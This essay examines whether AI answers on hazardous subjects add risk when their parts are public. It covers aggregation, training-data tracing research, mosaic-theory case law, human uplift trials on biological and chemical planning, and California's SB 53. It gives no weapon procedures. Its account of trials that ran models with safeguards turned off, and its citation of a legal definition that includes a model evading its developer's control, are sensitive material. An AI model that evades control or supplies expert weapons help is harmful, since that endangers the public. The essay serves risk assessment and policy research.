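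The department advised that the First Amendment would almost certainly not allow a general ban on publishing instructions that were already public. It still favoured a law against distributing them with the intention of helping a crime, or to a particular person who the distributor knew was planning one. As an example, it said that a professor of architecture may show students a bank's blueprints, but someone who gives them to robbers to help with a robbery is an accomplice, even if the blueprints came from a textbook or a newspaper.

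Congress passed such a law in 1999. The law covers explosives and weapons of mass destruction and carries a sentence of up to 20 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Prosecutors have to prove that the person who passed on the information intended it for a federal crime of violence, or knew that the recipient did, but they don't have to prove that the information was secret.

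## Answers put together from many scattered sources

The 1997 committee counted books and web texts that each dealt with bomb-making as a whole. A model's answer may instead combine one detail from a manual, another from a forum and a third from a lecture. This is called aggregation, and it produces an answer that none of the sources contains. It is a problem for the availability claim because a developer can show that every piece of an answer was public without showing that anyone had published the complete answer.

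Suppose someone asks a model how to restore a mantel clock that no longer runs. If a collectors' website has a guide to that exact clock, the model may give a copied answer by repeating or paraphrasing the guide. If no guide exists but six forum posts each explain one step, the model may combine them into a joined answer. If the clock has a fault that nobody has described, the model may still work out the cause from what it learned about gears, springs and other people's repairs, giving a reasoned answer that no document contains.

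A copied answer is the easiest to trace, since a search for support should find one page that states all of it. The same search can fail on a joined answer because no single page supports all of it. An investigator has to split the answer into steps and search for each one, or they may wrongly report that it has no source. Splitting helps much less with a reasoned answer. The documents that most influenced a diagnosis of a broken clock, for example, might be accounts of other clock repairs and a physics page about pendulums, which are relevant but don't give the cause of the fault.

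Many real answers will mix material from training data with the model's own reasoning. When asked about a faulty clock, the model might copy its advice on oil from one source, combine it with a cleaning method from another, and work out why the clock always stops at ten past four.

### When the parts are public but the whole is not

When the facts behind an answer are public, the answer is sometimes public too. If a shop's website lists the prices of six spare parts for a clock, their total cost is effectively public, because anyone can add six numbers.

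Joining the six forum posts takes more than that, because someone has to pick them out of thousands and no post mentions the other five. The posts also have to fit together, since advice about oil may be right for the clock in its author's photograph but wrong for the inherited one. Together, the posts may also imply something that none of them states. For example, one post says that a certain stamp on the back plate identifies the factory, and another says that this factory used soft brass, so its pivot holes wear out early. The two posts suggest that the inherited clock has worn pivot holes, though neither author was writing about that clock.

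To judge whether an answer combined from public facts was already public, it makes sense to ask how hard it would be for a person to combine them without the model. A defender of the availability claim could reply that whatever follows from public facts is itself public. By that standard, every theorem was public as soon as mathematicians had agreed on the axioms, and nobody could discover anything by thinking about published results.

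Suppose the clock's owner has a 70% chance of finding each of the six posts and judging it correctly. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting all six right is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. At 95% per post, it rises to about 74%. The per-post chances are hypothetical and only illustrate the arithmetic.

The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because an experienced hobbyist will tend to do well on all six posts and a beginner badly on most of them. Suppose half of all searchers have a 0.95 probability of getting each post right and the other half have a 0.45 probability. The average is still 0.7, but now about 37% of searchers get all six right. Almost all of those are hobbyists, and fewer than one beginner in a hundred succeeds. Searchers can also search again if the clock still won't run. With one more independent attempt at each post, a searcher with a 0.7 probability per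 attempt gets all six right about 57% of the time.

A model's errors compound in the same way. If it gets each of six steps right with a probability of 0.95, its whole answer is right only about 74% of the time. That would help the beginner greatly but would only save the hobbyist time. Only experiments with people can show how large such differences are in practice.

### Where models get facts and where they get methods

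In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the training data to look for a difference between copied and reasoned answers. They asked two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions each. The factual questions included the height of the world's tallest mountain and the year a university library opened, and each model got half of them right. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line, or solving a simple equation, and the models wrote out their steps.

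The researchers then used EK-FAC, a version of the influence formula, to rank 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer, and searched the top 500 (0.01%) for the answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they found it twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Both times the steps were in separate documents, as if one page had contained 7 − 4 = 3 and another 3 × 7 = 21. Even these two answers were therefore closer to being put together from several documents than copied from one.

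The documents contained more of the mathematical answers than this suggests. A keyword search of part of the 5 million documents found individual steps for 13 of the 20 two-step sums, and a complete answer for one, in documents that ranked outside the top 500. The highest-ranking documents often taught a method rather than giving the answer. Pages showing how to calculate a slope, in code or equations, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the others too, whereas each factual answer depended on mostly different documents.

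If the same is true of hazardous knowledge, tracing a plain fact will fairly often lead to a page that states it, while tracing troubleshooting advice will lead to textbooks that don't contain the answer.

One reason for caution is that the mathematics is very simple, and Ruis and colleagues leave other kinds of reasoning to future work. Another is that they searched only a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, because ranking the whole corpus would have taken too much computation. Pages outside the sample could not appear in the results, so the figures of 55% and 30% may understate how often the corpus stated the fact. The larger model's figure is probably lower because its factual questions were more obscure. The models may also have copied their mathematical answers from rare pages that the sample missed. The researchers think this unlikely, since many of the steps were in the sample and had little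 influence.

The spread of influence across training documents would be a poor guide to whether a model had copied an answer or reasoned it out. On average, individual documents did matter less for the mathematical answers than for the factual ones. But with the larger model, the top documents accounted for a bigger share of the total influence on the mathematical answers. The researchers suggest that this may be because a model has to see a fact many times to memorise it, though they allow that the result could be noise.

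*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) found a similar split between facts and reasoning using a different method. It measured how closely a model's output probabilities follow the frequency of related phrases in its training data. Larger models relied more on memorisation for factual questions, while their translations and reasoning were more novel.

### Facts that no training document states

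The methods in that experiment were written down. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) introduced a test of whether a model can also learn a fact that its training documents only hint at. The motivating case was a developer who removes every statement of a dangerous fact from the corpus but leaves indirect evidence of it in many other documents.

In their best-known task, they further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between well-known cities and a place called only "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but no training example said so, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away. The researchers did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 examples for each. When they asked which city a label stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. It could often also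 pick the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries.

The model seems to have identified the cities during training, because it essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt instead. In another task, models had to learn a coin's bias from individual flips. Telling a coin with a 70% chance of heads from one with an 80% chance, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. The researchers could use the trained models' probabilities to tell which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4.

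A search would find no document saying that City 50337 is Paris, and removing any one of 5,000 distances would hardly change the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues concede that their own test of influence methods has a related limit, because no set of documents fully isolates something a model acquires by combining examples.

Yet a person with the same examples and a globe could identify Paris in a few minutes. Each distance puts the city somewhere on a circle, and three circles usually meet at a single point. This is easy because the label shows that the examples belong together, and ordinary text rarely has one. Treutlein and colleagues set another task without a label, in which the models had to notice that numbers came from two simple rules. GPT-3.5 did poorly, though better than guessing. They concluded in 2024 that models of the time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences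 that would matter for safety.

In a follow-up, *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model could use facts from its training to find the best explanation for something new. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, always replies in German. The training included no examples of the chatbots' replies. After seeing one or more German replies in a conversation, GPT-4o identified itself as Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It did so 49% of the time before seeing any, so part of this was a preference for the name. GPT-4o failed to identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini identified none.

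A model can also draw false conclusions. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that a single mechanism produces both correct and false inferences from newly learned facts, because models associate concepts whether or not one causes the other. When a search finds no source for an answer, the model may have correctly inferred something new, or it may be wrong. The clock's owner can find out by trying the repair, but someone checking an answer on a hazardous subject would have to assess it without trying it.

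### Joining two facts

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives a simpler example: who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born? One page gives her birth year, 1989, and another gives that year's winner, Camilo José Cela. Anyone with a search engine can combine the two facts. Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to determine whether a model can do so without first writing down the year.

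Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four models on pairs of invented facts, such as whom a character had married and where that spouse was born, with the two facts in separate documents. The models knew each fact and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. They did no better than chance when they had to answer without writing out the steps. They succeeded without the steps if both facts were in the same training document, and could succeed if one was a real fact from pretraining.

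Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same gap in small models trained from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models got 97% of single facts right but could answer almost no questions that combined two, such as the birthday of someone's closest friend. The researchers then added training text that combined facts about some of the people. Accuracy on new two-fact questions rose to as much as 78% for those people but stayed at 1% or 2% for everyone else.

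Sceptics can argue from these results that when an answer seems to combine two sources, it probably has a single source containing all of it, which a better search might find. This argument assumes that models can join facts only where their training text had already joined them.

Larger models have weakened that argument. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026), Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and few writers would have put those two facts together. Answering immediately, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of such two-fact questions right and 34% of three-fact questions. The much older GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. With four facts, every model was at or near chance. Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning can't be turned off, so Greenblatt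 used a workaround and says there is a small chance that hidden reasoning raised its scores.

In ordinary use, models can write as many steps as they need, so joining two known facts is seldom a barrier. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that before answering a factual question, models mostly list candidate answers and related facts, and rarely write a chain of logic. The related facts help them recall the right answer. An investigator who can read these steps can use them as a list of what to search for in the training data.

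### How US law has treated compilations

Long before language models existed, American courts had to decide whether a collection of public facts is itself public. In *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists had asked for the FBI's summary of the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had alleged links to organised crime. They argued that arrests and convictions are public record, so a list of them could not be private. All nine justices agreed that the FBI could withhold it. The Supreme Court saw a great difference between a single computerised summary and records that someone might find after "a diligent search of courthouse files, county archives, and local police stations". It held that Medico had a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of the scattered records.

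The summary might have contained nothing new. The Court reasoned from the effort needed to find and collect the records, which makes practical obscurity the legal idea closest to findability. But the case concerned personal privacy and what an agency must release on request, and journalists could still visit the courthouses themselves.

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items only if it reveals an association or relationship that the individual items don't, and if this added information meets the usual standards for classification. If clocks were a matter of national security, a folder of the six forum posts would probably fail this test, because it only saves the reader time. A note explaining that the stamp and the soft brass point to worn pivot holes might pass. The order covers only information that the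 government owns, produced or controls, so officials could not use it to classify a chatbot's answer merely because the answer combined public web pages in a dangerous way.

In 1979 the US government sued under the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. The Act restricts information about nuclear weapons even when it originates outside the government. Morland said the article came from unclassified sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish while the case continued. He found that the article contained important concepts that were not public. He added that, even if some of the information was public, the court had to recognise the "human skills and expertise" involved in telling relevant material from irrelevant and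 making sense of it. In effect, he rejected the availability claim's third premise, that a person could easily do the same alone.

No appeals court ever ruled on that reasoning. During the case, a researcher for the defence found a weapons report on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, because officials had declassified it by mistake. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison printed a letter with similar information by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, and the government dropped the case. The article came out that November. Sceptics are right that determined outsiders put the pieces together, but Morland and Hansen had both worked hard on the subject, so their success is little evidence of what a casual reader could have done.

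Lawyers use the term "mosaic theory" for the idea that pieces of information that are harmless alone can be revealing together. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning when it let the CIA withhold the names of researchers and institutions that had worked on one of its programmes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a federal appeals court let the Justice Department withhold the names of people it had detained, partly because a full list might show terrorists how the investigation was going.

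An appeals court also applied this theory against the government in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), after police tracked a suspect's car by satellite for four weeks. Anyone on the street could have seen each trip, but the court reasoned that the chance of one stranger seeing all of them was practically nil, and that the whole pattern revealed far more than any single trip. The same reasoning applies to forum posts that are each public but that one person is very unlikely to find together. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 2012 for a different reason, that attaching the tracking device was a physical intrusion.

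Critics of the theory mostly accept that pieces of information can combine, but object to how officials and judges use the idea. The legal scholar David Pozen wrote in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005 that the theory was essentially valid but that agencies had applied it in ways nobody could disprove, and he urged judges to examine agencies' claims more closely. Orin Kerr, writing in 2012 about police surveillance, doubted that courts could decide consistently how much tracking was too much.

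The objection to applying this reasoning to language models is that it could justify withholding almost anything. Nearly any fact might be dangerous when combined with others, and someone who doesn't have to specify the combination could use the argument against a chemistry textbook or a bus timetable.

The best reply is to require anyone who says that a model's combined answer adds risk to state what it reveals that the individual sources don't, and why the people in question could not easily have combined them themselves. This is easier with a chatbot than with a request for government records, where an agency has to guess what an enemy might work out, because the model's answer already exists and an investigator can compare it with its sources step by step. For hazardous subjects, though, the investigator could not safely publish the comparison, so outsiders would have to take the result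 largely on trust, as judges often do with an agency's secret evidence.

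## Studies comparing people with a model and people with only the internet

Researchers can test directly whether people do as well without a model by giving two groups of similar people the same task. Both groups can use the web, but only one can also use a model. The group without the model is the internet-only baseline, and the other group's gain over it is the uplift.

This design tests the availability claim's third premise, that a person could find and use the public sources about as well without the model. Suppose 100 people who have never baked try to make a sourdough loaf over a weekend. All of them can use the web, and 50 also have a chatbot. If five people succeed with the web alone and 15 succeed with the chatbot, the premise looks false for these beginners, even if every sentence of the chatbot's advice is in a public recipe.

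Researchers can compare the two groups without tracing any answers, but the comparison can't show why people with the chatbot did better. The chatbot may have provided unpublished information, or it may have saved its users from searching through many public pages and relying on an incorrect one. If only one person in each group succeeds, the chatbot may be useless, or a weekend may be too short for a beginner with any kind of help.

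### The first trials

Two controlled trials from 2024 found that access to a language model gave people little advantage. In one, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack on paper, with or without a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the viability of the two groups' plans did not differ significantly. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap at least as large as the one observed would be common even if the models made no difference. The models dated from the summer of 2023.

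OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Biologists who had the model scored 0.88 points out of ten higher on accuracy than those with only the internet, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Peppin and colleagues' sceptical review drew on studies from this period.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the web. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

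Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each. Staff trained them in safety and gave them goals but didn't tell them how to reach those goals. Participants could attempt each of five tasks as often as they liked. The tasks stood in for parts of a longer procedure with both legitimate and harmful uses. Assessors didn't know which group had produced each result.

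The researchers registered their main outcome, completion of three core tasks, before the trial began. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models gave no detectable help on this measure.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned its size assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. They later calculated that if models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

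The researchers also combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and in people's ability. They estimated that access to language models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could complete a similar task with the web alone, about 28% would complete it with a language model, but anything from 15% to 52% would fit the interval. They put the probability that the effect was positive at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

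The model group also tended to do better on other measures. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without, a gap just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and statistically significant. The model group also finished this task about six days sooner.

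Sceptics can find support in the same figures. More than half of the internet-only group used public sources to teach themselves to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard for anyone without a mentor. For that task the third premise is roughly true, though the effort required was not equal.

An earlier pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, compared the same two conditions with ten novices. The people with a model did somewhat better, but in a group that small the difference could easily be due to chance.

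### Questions answered at a computer

The effect was much larger when people did all the work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most did one task, either with models or without them.

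The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in each group. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high.

The researchers collected people's best guesses at intervals. On most benchmarks, scores kept improving for people with models but barely changed for people with only the internet. When people in the internet-only group reported complete certainty, they were right about 35% of the time, compared with about 45% for people with models. Finding information includes recognising that a source is correct, and novices were bad at this on these questions.

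The model group did better on seven of the eight benchmarks, but the eighth matters most for the availability claim. On that one, the researchers gave everyone the published paper that described the method they needed. The internet-only group scored 0.582 and the model group 0.534, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants who had the paper only needed to read it, not search for the method. If they are right, the models' advantage on other tasks may have come largely from finding the right source. However, this is only one task, the researchers accidentally left out part of its instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help.

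Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. The experts could use the web but not a model, and they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have done better with more time.

### Plans made from scratch and plans revised

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tested one of the company's models before its release. They recruited 527 people with little technical training and gave each a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. The participants wrote plans, which nobody carried out. Experts then scored the plans on qualities such as accuracy and completeness, without knowing which participants had used the model.

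The trial tested separately whether a model helps people write a plan and whether it helps them improve one they have already written. For the first test, the researchers compared the plans of people who used the model from the start with those of people who had only a traditional search engine. For the second, some of the people who had planned without the model returned for a second day and revised their plans with it, and the researchers compared each person's two plans.

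A domain counted as showing material uplift only if both comparisons showed statistically significant gains of at least 10% of the scale on the same measure. Only the radiological domain met this standard. The chemical domain showed some gain when people revised their plans, but not in the plans' technical quality. In at least one domain, the two comparisons gave significant results in opposite directions, so a trial of only one kind of help would have been misleading.

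These rules make a false alarm unlikely, but they can miss a model that helps people start a plan but adds nothing to a finished one. In the second comparison, nobody spent a second day revising without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day's work.

Two results show why testing a model by itself is not enough. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans were materially better than what people produced with public tools. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and that the model no longer crossed the threshold when retested.

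### Developers' own trials

Most trials of the newest models come from the companies that make them. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by comparing groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to write a hazardous plan. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the results. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the level of uplift that requires stricter protections, and released the model with them. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers. It lists this trial and none at the other six, although OpenAI had published its own the year before.

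In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by recruiting biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise and giving them 16 hours to write a long technical protocol. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors and wrote significantly better protocols than the six people with only the internet. Nobody wrote a protocol that would have worked. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 errors notable.

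A trial for Claude Mythos 5 compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift but calls it moderate elsewhere in the same document. With three people in the comparison group, one unusually able or unlucky chemist could change the result.

In other exercises, nobody worked without the model. In one, teams of biologists and chatbot specialists designed a defence against a crop disease in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. That estimate may be right, but it wasn't tested against a team working without AI.

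Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the company may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, since the result is unlikely to change its assessment. The card's table of chemical and biological evaluations lists no such trials, but the card does report ratings from experts who worked with the model. They used a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means the model offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. In effect, each expert was judging from memory whether the model's information was already public, and their ratings differed widely. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges the company to run more evaluations with people and to commission independent ones.

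### Why the results differ

The trials vary in so many ways that a single average would mean little.

| Trial | People | Work | Models | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks | Mid-2025, several companies | No significant gain on the main outcome |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and design problems | 2025, several companies | Accuracy up from about 5% to over 17% |
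| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little training | Written plans | An unreleased Amazon model | Material uplift in one of four domains |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 18 biologists with doctorates | Written protocols | 2026 | Significantly fewer flaws, none workable |

The type of work probably explains a good deal. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down, such as judging by touch whether dough has proved long enough, so a model trained mostly on text can convey little of it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. For some skills, a public video may be more useful than a chatbot's explanation.

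If the crucial skill is tacit, meaning that it isn't written down anywhere, it is wrong to say that everything a person needs is already public. But if a model can't supply that skill either, it adds little, which supports the sceptics' separate argument that a lack of information isn't what holds attackers back.

Critics think people have relied too much on this barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) point out that “tacit knowledge” covers every kind of laboratory know-how, including basic skills. They warn against treating inexperience as a security strategy. The novices who taught themselves to grow cells are evidence for their view.

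Bad advice, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, contributed to the weak laboratory result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), of SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and reported that the models were frequently wrong. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Hong and colleagues had already found that, on one task, people with models requested materials sooner than the internet-only group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

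The trial ended in August 2025, and participants got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end, so it is a poor guide to the far more capable models available in December 2026. Better advice from these models might still not help people finish more work, and only another trial with people could settle that.

Many participants also used the models poorly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph to a model. On two of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks, models alone scored 49% and 61%, while novices using models scored 25% and 42%. Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview alone made slightly fewer critical errors than the biologists using it. Heavier use would not obviously help, since the laboratory participants who used models most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

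Beginners have more to gain from a model than experts do, but they are less able to notice its mistakes. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the biologists gained more than the students. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where they knew least, but one warned that this might be an illusion, because people have trouble seeing errors outside their own field.

Refusals may have hidden some of the models' knowledge in the earliest studies. RAND's teams used public versions, and some had trouble getting answers. Hong and colleagues turned the filters off, and OpenAI provided research versions that refused less. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the people with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. A trial with refusals in place measures what a product adds for the public, but researchers need a version that answers to test whether the model can provide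 information a person couldn't find.

### What critics say about the trials

Peppin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that research on AI and biological risk was often speculative, immature in its methods and short on detail. The larger trials since then have fixed some of these problems. Hong and colleagues published their choice of main outcome in advance and hid the group assignments from the assessors, and Gupta and colleagues set their thresholds before judging the results. Company trials with six or three people in the comparison group are still open to the criticism, especially when the company publishes only a paragraph about them.

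Ho and Berg of the research group Epoch AI, whom Hong and colleagues cite, raised a different problem in 2025. They argued that benchmarks don't capture the hands-on skill needed to carry out a procedure. If so, a novice who answers three times as many questions correctly may be no closer to carrying one out. The laboratory trial is the best evidence on this so far, and its main result partly supports their argument, since models from the same generation that did so well on benchmarks made little difference to who finished the work.

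Even that trial left a lot out, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to join the tasks into one continuous project. Written plans are even further from real events, because experts can only estimate whether a plan would succeed. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, focuses largely on this gap between what evaluations measure and an estimate of real risk.

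These are serious objections to using uplift trials to forecast attacks, but they matter less when the trials are used to test the third premise, which is only about whether people do as well with public sources alone. The gap on written questions is evidence about that premise, regardless of what a novice could then do in a laboratory. Critics of the availability claim also sometimes conclude more than the trials support. Zhang and colleagues infer from their results that models may be lowering a historic barrier to weapons development, including tacit knowledge, but their study involved no laboratory work.

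The companies and funders have an interest in the results. Amazon and Anthropic tested their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the laboratory trial. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board and commented on the trial's design but had no authority over it.

### AI answers in an ordinary web search

An internet-only group is harder to create than it was in 2023, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. Someone who types a question into Google may read a model's answer without choosing to use one. If this happens in the comparison group, both groups have had help from AI, and the trial will tend to understate uplift.

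The two studies of novices that used several companies' models took precautions to keep the internet group from using AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, including the summaries in search results, on the participants' devices and on the network. In the exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported some use of AI, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues told people to use Google's "Web" tab, which omits the AI summary. They could not rule out chatbot use elsewhere, but most of those who did the written tasks worked on site for hourly pay, with no bonus for good scores and little reason to cheat. Gupta and colleagues say their comparison group had a "traditional search engine", and Anthropic says its group for Opus 4 had "basic internet resources". Neither description makes clear whether AI summaries appeared.

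Participants can still encounter AI-written text on the web when the summaries are blocked. A baking site they visit may have chatbot-written articles, and no firewall can reliably detect them.

The precautions also make the internet-only group unlike the public. Someone at home today has AI summaries, free chatbots and forums where strangers answer questions. Hong and colleagues let people read forums but not post, and blocked email and messaging, so the internet-only group couldn't send a photograph of a failed attempt to an experienced friend. Studies like this may therefore overstate how badly people would do without a model, at least for harmless work that they could discuss openly.

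### Other AI models as the baseline

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared people using two different models, with no internet-only group. Ten people used Beam, which Reflection AI, an American company, made available for anyone to download. Another ten used Kimi K3, an earlier downloadable model from Moonshot. None of the 20 had a scientific education, and each had five hours to write a technical plan using only the assigned model. An expert then graded the plans against 14 weighted criteria.

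The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but nearly all of that difference came from one person. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and says it can conclude only that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

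The trial's design doesn't support that conclusion. Uplift is the gain over what people could do without a model, and everyone in the trial had one. The many zeros suggest that five hours with either model was not enough for most beginners, but we can't tell whether the person who scored 56 could have done so with the web alone. Groups of ten are also too small to detect rare successes. If one novice in twenty could do well with a model, a group of ten would include no such person about 60% of the time.

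The company chose Kimi K3 to find out whether releasing Beam would add to what comparable downloadable models already offer. There is a good case for this comparison, because a marginal-risk assessment that ignored existing models would attribute to Beam risk that already existed. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back, and anyone refused by a new model can turn to the old one. If Kimi K3 gives a beginner the same help as Beam, withholding Beam protects nobody from that kind of help and deprives everyone else of Beam's benefits.

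Every release can then look harmless compared with the last. For example, if 10% of beginners can bake a good loaf using only the web, and a rule permits any new chatbot that raises the rate by no more than three percentage points over the best one already available, the rate could reach 40% after ten releases. Every developer would have followed the rule, and no assessment would have measured the full thirty-point increase.

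Benchmark scores show a similar pattern. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work, Zhang and colleagues' internet-only novices scored 10% and experts scored 31%. Reflection AI gave a later release of the test to 13 downloadable models, including Beam. All 13 scored at least 48%, and Beam came first with 61%, only 0.3 points ahead of the next model. The two versions of the test may not be strictly comparable, and a test score does not measure uplift. Still, by this measure Beam offers much more than a beginner can get from searching the web, but almost nothing more than its rivals.

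Counting other models as public sources also changes the availability claim into a claim that another company's model will provide the knowledge. That may be true even if no document states the answer and no beginner could have worked it out. The claim can also become circular if two developers each cite the other's model. California's frontier-AI law avoids this by not accepting another foundation model as the public source.

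Whether a free model counts as a public source depends partly on how hard it is to use. Beam has 501 billion weights, far too many for an ordinary home computer, so most people would need to rent hardware or find a company that runs the model. A model behind a company's filters is even less available, since it may refuse to answer the questions at issue. An assessor who treats such a model as a public source is assuming that its safeguards fail.

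Existing models are the right baseline for deciding whether releasing one more would make matters worse. But to find out whether models give people more than published documents do, the comparison group has to work without any model. A developer could report both comparisons, since only the one with a model-free group would show the change that has accumulated over earlier releases. Such a group is becoming harder to assemble, because AI-written pages are spreading across the web and more people have learned something from a chatbot.

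## What laws and official guidance accept as evidence

California and New York have both written a version of the availability claim into law. California's SB 53, which took its final form in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive of AI legislation, gives the definition on which most of these duties depend. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

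- provided "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition then makes an exception for anything a model tells its user that is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" elsewhere, as long as the other source is not itself a foundation model. A foundation model is any model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so the term covers all the well-known chatbots.

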